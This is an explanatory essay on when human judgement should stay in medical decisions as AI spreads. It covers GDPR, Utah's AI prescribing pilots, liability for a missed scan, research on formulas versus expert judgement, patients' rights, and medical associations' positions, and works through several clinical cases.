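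The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closer to a right to a human decision. Under Article 22, people can object to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. When the decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also provide safeguards, such as the chance to have a person review the case.

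Having a person sign off on an algorithm's decision is not enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a bank "draws strongly" on that score. By the same reasoning, a risk model's score could count as an automated decision if doctors nearly always follow it, although the court has not ruled on a medical case.

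### Screening systems that act alone

American law lets some software make a diagnosis without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

In the trial behind the authorisation, the system had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% in 819 patients. If 100 of every 1,000 patients screened had the disease, it would miss 13 of them and refer about 80 people without it. A specialist examines everyone it refers and catches the false alarms, but nobody checks the patients it clears until their next screening. The trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

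In England, hospitals use a system called DERM to sort photographs of suspicious moles and other skin lesions, and it can clear some patients without a dermatologist's review. In 2025, NICE conditionally recommended it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than screening by letting AI systems prescribe drugs in pilot programs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allowed this under its power to suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, to see whether the rule should change. These systems don't order tests, but the pilots are the clearest example of a US state deciding step by step when to remove a doctor's review.

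Since January 2026, Doctronic's system has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions. Patients pay $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Legion Health has a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes its review stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and issues a first prescription for a cream or gel.

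News reports disagree about whether doctors check each acne case. The headline of Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, suggests that they do not. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go to a pharmacy and about 500 more afterwards.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent Utah doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. In the later stages, which the company must qualify for, doctors review cases only afterwards.

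| Pilot | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | A doctor approves each renewal, for at least 250 in each drug group | A clinician reviews each renewal soon after it goes out | Reviewers check a random sample of about 10% |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | A clinician approves the first 250; more than 98% must agree with the AI | Clinicians review the next 1,000 afterwards; 99% must agree | Reviewers check samples and any incidents |
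| Nolla, first acne prescriptions | Two doctors approve each prescription | Doctors review cases weekly, if agreement has reached 95% with no missed safety stop | Doctors check at least 10% each month |

Some details remain inconsistent. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one doctor in the first stage and daily reviews in the second.

The acne system must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. It can't prescribe pills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

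In a letter of April 20, 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That is a fair reason not to stop the first stage, but it does not show whether the later stages will be safe.

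The early results have the same limit. About three months in, Doctronic had reported no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The worst disagreement between the AI and a clinician carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

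The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and that it tended to be too cautious. The slides call this caution good, but a system that sends too many patients to a doctor saves less of the doctors' time. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, but that is the company's own figure.

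A first stage of 250 cases can't rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 250 led to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 12 in every 1,000 renewals. The larger second stage can reveal rarer problems, but in that stage the patient may have taken the drug before a doctor sees the case.

Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises questions about whether the software is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission, and whether an AI tool may write a first prescription.

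According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, an Illinois law of August 2025 was one of the first to prohibit AI in therapeutic decisions about mental health. By contrast, ALEC, a conservative group that drafts bills for states, has published a model law for autonomous systems, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The act exempts software that only advises a clinician who remains responsible for the decision.

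### One missed scan and four possible defendants

Suppose a woman comes to an American emergency department short of breath. The hospital's software puts her risk of a clot in the lung at 1% and recommends no scan, but it cannot read a note about her recent knee operation, which raises the risk. The doctor has seen the note but agrees with the recommendation and sends her home. Two days later a clot kills her, and her family sues.

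The claim against the doctor is the most familiar. The family must prove that a reasonably careful doctor would have ordered the scan, and that not ordering it caused her death. The software's advice is evidence about what was reasonable, but it does not excuse the doctor. Here the doctor knew about the operation, so the family has a good case.

The claim can still fail on causation, because in many states the family must show that the scan would more likely than not have saved her. If 30 of 100 such patients die without treatment and 10 die with it, treatment would have prevented 20 of the 30 deaths, or 67%, and the family can succeed. If 18 die with treatment, it would have prevented only 12 of the 30, or 40%, and the claim fails. Some states would then let the family recover some damages for her lost chance of survival.

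The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. Many emergency doctors are contractors, which makes a claim against the hospital harder. Courts often still allow one if the patient reasonably thought the doctor worked for the hospital. The family could also argue that the hospital itself was careless because it never tested the software on its own patients or told doctors that the software ignored some notes. Surveys suggest that many hospitals could not show they had made such checks.

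A claim against the developer is harder. The family would argue that the software's design was defective, or that the developer failed to warn of its blind spot. Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts have often hesitated to treat software as one. The developer can also argue that it warned the hospital and the doctor, who were responsible for passing the information on or acting on it. Federal law blocks most such claims if the software went through the FDA's most demanding approval process, but most medical AI goes through an easier process, and claims over it are still allowed. The developer's contract may also require the hospital to pay any damages.

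A new EU Product Liability Directive will make this claim easier. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove.

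The insurer has no part in this case because nobody asked it to pay for a scan. If the doctor had ordered one and the insurer had refused, the family's rights would depend on the patient's plan. If she had the plan through an employer, ERISA would limit the family to recovering the price of the scan. If she had bought the policy herself, they could sue under state law for breach of contract and, in many states, for bad faith. The doctor could still be liable after a refusal. In *Wickline v. State* (1986), a California appeals court said that a doctor who gives in to a payer's limits without protest remains responsible for the patient.

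Utah's pilots divide responsibility in advance. Each prescription goes out under a named doctor's licence, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of use. The office's earlier contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), preserves patients' right to sue and makes the company cover any claims against the state agencies. In the pilots' later stages, the named doctor could face a lawsuit over a prescription she first saw after the patient had started using it.

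### Why a doctor can lose either way

In the clot case, the doctor could be held liable for following the software. If it had recommended a scan and she had overruled it, she could be held liable for that instead, and the record would contain a time-stamped warning that she dismissed. Courts judge both decisions by what a reasonable doctor would have done, but they do so after the patient has been harmed, when the wrong choice looks more obvious than it did at the time.

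An experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 suggests that jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something that AI found. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. When AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when AI had found it. Real jurors also hear experts and discuss the case with each other, so the percentages may differ in a real trial.

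A doctor can reduce both risks by ordering the scan whatever the software advises. Patients who develop cancer decades after a needless CT scan can almost never trace it to that scan, so they rarely sue, while the family of a patient with a missed clot knows which decision to blame. A doctor who follows correct advice to skip a test therefore accepts a legal risk for little legal benefit.

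## When should human judgement stay in the decision?

Fear of a lawsuit is a poor guide to which decisions people should keep, though it may determine whether a doctor follows the software. Hospitals and insurers can have a clinician decide every case, let software decide with a clinician available to any patient or colleague who asks, or let software decide alone while people set its thresholds and audit its results. Deciding every case takes far more of clinicians' time than auditing a sample, so it matters which of these arrangements an argument for human judgement supports.

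### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons between experts' own judgement and formulas that combined the evidence mechanically. The formulas did at least as well as the experts, although many were crude. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. In a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5%.

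In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes tries to explain why experts predict less well than formulas. He describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded its features and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula applied to the features they had recorded did predict survival. The doctors could identify the relevant features but were bad at combining them. Part of a formula's advantage is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts.

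Much of this evidence comes from outside medicine. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole decisions in Pennsylvania, and *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (Bishop and Trout) includes a formula that predicted the prices of Bordeaux wines better than professional tasters did.

The results are less one-sided for diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors' own judgement. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, and in nine of those 36 the rule also cleared more patients. In eight comparisons the rule missed more cases but gave fewer false alarms, and in the other two it missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms. The reviewers think the differences probably arise because rules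 and doctors use different thresholds. If so, a doctor who looks less accurate than a rule may be more afraid of missing something, and which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Handing over whole tasks

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went much further than Meehl. According to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, they argued that language models rival or outperform doctors at five tasks, including choosing diagnostic tests. They expect AI working alone to do better than doctors at some, and perhaps many, kinds of medical work by 2030. Physicians Practice (2026) quotes their claim that having people correct AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Two of the four have a stake in the outcome. Advisory Board (2026) identifies Vinod Khosla as a venture capitalist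 and Neal Khosla as the chief executive of Curai Health.

Their claim about human review fits the experiments in which doctors using AI did no better than the AI alone. But it applies only where AI is consistently better than doctors, and nobody has shown that for ordering tests on real patients. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary that takes the same results seriously, compares such experiments to licensing exams and accepts that they don't reflect the breadth of a doctor's work.

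The physician Sumant Ranji urges caution for a different reason. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he recalls that hospitals have spent decades identifying and measuring processes associated with good outcomes. The five tasks in the *JAMA* essay are such processes. In the heart trials, software often improved the process of detection without clearly reducing deaths.

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who study medical AI, want doctors and software to share fewer tasks. Rajpurkar said radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it", according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. In one of their proposed arrangements, AI gathers background from the patient's record before the radiologist reads the scan. In another, the radiologist reads the scan first and AI turns the findings into a structured conclusion. In a third, described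 in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, AI takes some cases, radiologists take others, and they handle the rest together.

Dividing cases this way could suit test ordering, but somebody has to sort the patients, and a patient with an unusual problem may look routine. Rajpurkar himself says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that "we're not there yet" with systems that can manage the range of tasks a senior trainee handles.

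The case for delegating decisions to software is strongest where doctors are scarce, because the alternative may be no assessment at all. The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people need assessing for a disease that 100 of them have, and the only doctor has time for 200. If she saw 200 at random and found 90% of the cases among them, she would find about 18. Software that assessed everyone and caught only 70% of cases would find 70. If the doctor had to approve every decision the software made, she would again reach only 200 people.

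She could do better by seeing only the patients the software flags. If it correctly flags 70 ill people and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones, she has time to see all 160. Nobody would examine the 30 ill people the software misses, so the district would need to audit some of the patients it clears. The arrangement also helps only if the district can treat the ill people it finds.

### The broken leg

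Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in a 1989 article in *Science* that group statistics are relevant to decisions about one person. Someone forced to play Russian roulette once, with either one bullet or five in the revolver, would not think the choice between them arbitrary. The argument answers a common objection to formulas, which is that they describe groups while a doctor treats one person. Meehl's book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it a fatal mistake to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so.

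Meehl did accept the narrower objection that a person may know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the formula. Doctors also come across such facts, as with the UCLA patient who had a new pancreas. The claim that formulas outperform human judgement assumes that both use the same evidence, and in these cases they do not.

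People often mistake an unusual case for a broken leg. Suppose a formula decides 1,000 cases, ten of which contain a decisive fact it lacks. A clinician who overrules it only in those ten prevents ten errors. If she also overrules it in 40 others because they seem unusual, and the formula was right in 36 of them, she corrects 14 errors in total but creates 36. The patients would have been better off if she had never intervened. Meehl's example is persuasive because the broken leg is certain and almost settles the matter, unlike the impression that a patient "doesn't look like a heart attack".

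Designers can write common exceptions into a rule, as the Ottawa team did with patients who are not fully alert. Language models further weaken the case for human judgement, because they can read notes that an older risk model would ignore, such as one about a recent knee operation. But no software can use information that nobody has recorded, such as the sound of a child's cry.

The broken leg argument therefore requires someone who sees or hears the patient and can add a fact or stop the process. That person could be a nurse, and doesn't have to decide the case again from the beginning. The Hodgkin's study supports the same division of work, since its doctors were good at observing but bad at combining their observations.

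### Patients who weigh the risks differently

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019) that software which ranks treatments by a single goal, such as the longest survival, imposes that goal on patients who may not share it. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, think doctors must keep the job of weighing each patient's circumstances and accepting risk, however accurate AI becomes.

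McDougall's own remedy is software that takes account of a patient's values, which need not involve a doctor. A program could ask patients how much they dread needless treatment and adjust the thresholds accordingly. Doctors have no special authority over those values, and a hurried doctor may never ask about them.

But many patients arrive without settled views for a questionnaire to collect. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), stress that doctors help patients form preferences as well as act on them. People's stated weights can also conflict with their choices, as they did among the postgraduates who disagreed about HIV drugs. In Basu's pilot, the language models' responses mentioned what the patient wanted, but their recommendations barely changed.

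Only some decisions need such a conversation. In the earlier threshold example, testing was best for one patient when the probability of disease was between 3.3% and 39%. For another patient, who was twice as averse to unnecessary treatment, the range was 5.3% to 58%. Testing was therefore best for both patients between 5.3% and 39%.

| Chance of disease | Best choice for the first patient | Best choice for the second patient |
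|---|---|---|
| 2% | No test | No test |
| 4% | Test | No test |
| 20% | Test | Test |
| 45% | Treat without testing | Test |

Asking about this preference would change the two patients' care at 4% or 45%, but not at 2% or 20%, where both should get the same care. Software could run this calculation across the range of values that patients commonly hold and send a patient to a clinician whenever the recommended care differs within that range, but people would still have to choose the range.

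### Someone to answer for the decision

Parsons and Rodman also say that doctors must take responsibility for the outcome. If a woman dies because nobody scanned her, her family can reasonably expect an explanation from somebody who could have acted differently and has something to lose. Software can't meet that expectation, even if it can generate an apology, because it has no licence to lose and can't resolve to be more careful.

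This is a good reason for someone to be responsible, but it doesn't mean that person must approve each case. A laboratory director can take responsibility for a machine that runs thousands of second blood tests automatically, because the director chose the limits and can switch it off. A doctor who signs a refusal after 1.2 seconds knows little about the decision she is responsible for. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because she takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

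The better requirement is a named person with real power over the algorithm's threshold, its monitoring and the decision to stop using it. Hospitals would have to name that person in advance, because after an accident the developer, the hospital and the doctor can each blame the others.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people can answer for a decision without being able to explain how the software reached it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies patients' moods. Convincing explanations in medicine have also often turned out to be wrong. London would rather have proof that a system is accurate at a specific task than a plausible account of its reasoning.

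London's argument is persuasive for an ECG model that researchers can check against ultrasound scans. It is less persuasive when a hospital has results only for the patients doctors chose to test, because the proof of accuracy the argument requires may not exist. Such proof, drawn from thousands of patients, also does little to help a patient who thinks the software has her history wrong.

### Refusing and contesting a decision

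Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether. They cite the doctor's part in shaping patients' preferences, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable worries about what AI will do to health care as a whole. In a second paper from 2020, *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, they list what a patient needs to know to challenge a result: what data the system used, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between software and staff.

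Letting patients request a human review takes much less clinician time than reviewing every decision. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 10,000 decisions takes 1,667 hours. If only 5% of patients request a review, it takes 83 hours. But the patients who ask are not necessarily those with the worst decisions. Only about 12% of refusals in Medicare Advantage lead to an appeal, and patients who are unconscious or don't speak the language may be unable to ask.

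Patients also need to know that a decision was made before they can contest it. Insurers send a letter when they refuse a test, but a patient whom a risk model classes as low risk may never learn that anyone considered a scan. A hospital could tell such patients that software had advised against a test and offer them a review. That would probably lead to some needless tests, since in the earlier survey 87% of people said they would want a cancer test at a risk of 1%.

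Patients may also find it hard to refuse AI in practice. A doctor who has already seen the software's answer cannot then give an independent assessment. A patient who wants one would need a second doctor who has not seen the answer, and a small hospital may be unable to provide that at night.

### Trust, and what patients want

Joshua Hatherley argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) that people can rely on software, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot properly trust it. Hatherley uses "trust" to mean a relationship between people in which one can betray the other. If doctors come to defer to software, patients will depend on something they can't trust in this sense, and the relationship between doctor and patient, which is central to medicine, may weaken.

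Patients already rely on laboratory machines they have never seen, partly because they trust the people who run them. A hospital that tested its software honestly and admitted its mistakes could earn similar trust. The physician Robert Wachter, who debated the *JAMA* essay with its authors, accepts that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he thinks they neglect the many other things doctors bring to a visit, which patients may continue to value. For example, a frightened patient may want a doctor to explain why she doesn't need a scan, even if software made the recommendation.

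In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. More respondents expected AI to reduce mistakes (40%) than to increase them (27%), but 57% expected it to harm the relationship between patients and doctors. ChatGPT had been released only weeks earlier, so views may have changed. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* reports strong opposition among patients to AI reading scans without a radiologist's oversight.

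People may resist medical AI because they believe a machine will overlook what is unusual about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a person would carry it out, compared with 26% when a computer would. Across their experiments, this belief seemed to explain the reluctance, which faded when a doctor kept the final decision.

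Christopher Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked Americans to imagine choosing between a human specialist and an AI clinic. Just over half (53%) chose the specialist. People were more likely to choose the AI clinic if their family doctor said it was more accurate, or if the clinic had trained counsellors who would listen to them.

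None of these studies asked who should decide whether a patient gets a test. They suggest that patients want someone to listen to them and want their own doctor to vouch for the system, but neither wish requires a doctor to sign every blood-test order.

### What the medical associations want

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, took a position in October 2025 that leaves unclear whether AI may ever act without a physician's review. The WMA (2025) defines "physician-in-the-loop" to mean that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and have final authority over them, before they affect care. But the preamble accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" under human accountability. The preamble would therefore allow an eye-screening system that clears patients by itself, even though the definition requires a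 physician to review each result first.

The WMA's position on patients' rights is close to Ploug and Holm's. It wants patients to be able, "where feasible", to refuse AI and request a human-only assessment, and to dispute recommendations they think are wrong. It also wants them to be able to dispute insurers' coverage decisions. Where patients can't understand the technical details, the WMA would let them consent to how people govern the system. This is similar to the trust in institutions that could answer Hatherley's objection.

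The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, is more restrictive about AI that works alone. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 its delegates voted to seek laws requiring autonomous tools, including those for diagnosis, to work at the direction of the treating physician. They also asked for a study of how states might license such systems. By November the association had adopted a policy on licensing, summed up in the title of the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. A framework from October is less restrictive and requires AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*).

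The AMA has also worked with the Digital Medicine Society to publish a list of five lasting responsibilities of physicians, which include human connection and clinical judgement. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) presents the list as a basis for further work on how practice, payment and education should change. The list describes a doctor's role as a whole and doesn't settle which individual decisions software may take.

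The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. He may be right about performing a test, but the *JAMA* essay is about choosing one, which is harder to dismiss as a technicality. The AMA represents people whose income and standing depend on the answer, and the Khoslas have invested in the alternative, but neither interest shows that an argument is wrong.

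### Automatic approval, human refusal

Many proposals let software approve a test but allow only a clinician to refuse one. California's law and Medicare's pilot both work this way. The AMA's policies are broadly consistent with this approach. An earlier policy supported automation that speeds up prior authorization, and in June 2026 the AMA opposed AI as a substitute for a physician's review of coverage. Imaging Technology News' *AMA Issues New Principles for AI Development, Deployment and Use* adds that insurers' systems must not remove human review of individual circumstances.

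This difference makes sense because a wrong refusal can leave a dangerous disease untreated, and the insurer that refuses also keeps the money. According to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), 61% of doctors told the AMA they were concerned that AI was leading to more refusals. That figure doesn't measure how many refusals AI has caused.

However, the arrangement does little to reduce overtesting. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests for a CT scan, software approves 9,000, and clinicians review the other 1,000 and refuse 600. If 20% of the automatic approvals are wrong, 1,800 people have a scan they did not need. At the average rate of one cancer for every 900 scans, the radiation will eventually cause about two cancers, and some of the 1,800 will also go through biopsies or months of worry over chance findings. If 13% of the refusals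 are wrong, as in the federal inspector's sample, 78 people miss a scan they should have had. If one in 20 of those people has a serious disease that the scan would have found, about four are diagnosed late or never.

The late diagnoses are probably the greater harm, since cancers from the needless scans would mostly appear decades later, so it makes sense for clinicians to review refusals first. But the shares of needless scans and serious diseases are invented, and different figures could make the cancers the greater harm. An insurer could estimate the share of needless scans by having doctors review 200 automatic approvals each year. If 20% were needless, they would find about 40.

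Insurers' reviews have faults, but the insurer is often the only party that gains by stopping a needless test, and automatic approval removes that check. The test reassures the patient, protects the doctor from a lawsuit and earns the hospital a fee, so none of them has much reason to question it. Doctors who earn money from tests also benefit when approvals are easy and refusals are hard, which is relevant when their associations propose such rules.

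Reviewing refusals more carefully than approvals also makes less sense when the test is risky. An unnecessary MRI does little direct harm, but an unnecessary cardiac catheterization can cause a stroke. A person should therefore examine the decision to approve a risky test as carefully as the decision to refuse it.

### A repeat blood count

Hardly any of the arguments for involving a person in every decision apply when a patient in hospital with pneumonia has had a stable blood count for three days and software predicts little change tomorrow. Repeat counts suited a risk model at Stanford, and patients' preferences about a routine count seldom differ much.

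The broken leg argument still has some force, since a nurse may notice that the patient has started bleeding. The software could therefore cancel the test by default and let any nurse or doctor restore it with one click, without giving a reason. Clinicians would set the level of certainty needed to cancel. The hospital could run 2% of the cancelled tests anyway, which would give it 200 results per 10,000 cancellations to check against the predictions.

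In the Stanford pilot, the software only advised doctors, and nobody has shown that cancelling tests automatically is equally safe. A hospital could begin automatic cancellation on ordinary wards and leave out intensive care, where a blood count can change quickly.

### An unclear chest pain

Whyte told Owens he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most people would probably agree, and several of the arguments support that view. Decisive facts may be visible only at the bedside, catheterization carries risks that patients weigh differently, and old records contain little information about patients whom doctors did not test.

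Doctors alone do not do well enough either. In the American heart attack study, they tested only 38% of the patients at highest risk. Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes in tired and short of breath, with a vague ache in her chest. The model puts her risk of a serious heart problem in the next month at 8%, well above the 2% at which guidelines suggest considering a test. The doctor thinks she looks well and wants to send her home.

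The fact that a patient looks well could lower the estimated risk of a heart problem from 8% to 2% only if looking well were more than four times as common among patients without a heart problem as among those with one. For that to be true, fewer than a quarter of patients with a heart problem could look well. A doctor who knows that a recent scan of the patient's heart arteries was normal may have evidence that strong. A general impression is probably weaker evidence, particularly when the patient's symptoms aren't typical.

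Different decisions about this woman need different levels of human involvement. An ECG is quick and harmless, and triage nurses often start one under a standing instruction before any doctor arrives, so software could reasonably order it. The WMA's definition of physician-in-the-loop, read literally, would forbid even that. The decision on catheterization should stay with a doctor and the patient, who can discuss her fears and the risks she is willing to take.

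If a doctor wants to send a patient home against the model's recommendation, the hospital could ask a second doctor to examine the patient without seeing the first doctor's opinion or the model's recommendation. That would use clinicians' time on the few patients for whom the doctor's judgement and the model's recommendation differ most. This approach would need a trial, because the second doctor might form the same mistaken impression as the first.

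### An insurer's refusal of a scan

A man with two weeks of lower back pain asks his insurer to pay for an MRI. Software marks the request as not meeting the guidelines, which may well be correct. The Choosing Wisely campaign advises against early scans for ordinary back pain because they often show harmless wear and can lead to needless surgery. But his doctor's notes mention new numbness between the legs, which can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine. He may need surgery within a day or two.

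Nearly every argument for keeping a person in the decision applies to this refusal. The decisive fact is in the notes, nobody at the insurer has seen the patient, and the insurer gains if he goes without the scan. A clinician should therefore read the notes before any refusal, and the patient should be able to reach an outside doctor quickly if the insurer still refuses. His own doctor needs to know the reason for the refusal in order to challenge it. Henry reports that the AMA wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, the sources and the version of any tool behind a refusal, which matches much of Ploug and Holm's list.

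A reviewer cannot protect a patient if the company allows only a few seconds for each request or bases the reviewer's pay on what they refuse. People who do not share in the savings have to check both the reviewers' work and the cut-off that determines which requests reviewers see. The AMA's delegates asked for a full audit of each tool at least once a year, and another whenever the model, its training data or the guidelines change materially.

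An audit of this kind doesn't need a large sample. The federal inspector reviewed 250 refusals, enough to estimate that the true share of wrong ones was probably between 9% and 17%. If regulators drew a similar sample from each large insurer every year and had independent doctors read the full records, they could tell which insurers' reviewers were catching mistakes like this one.
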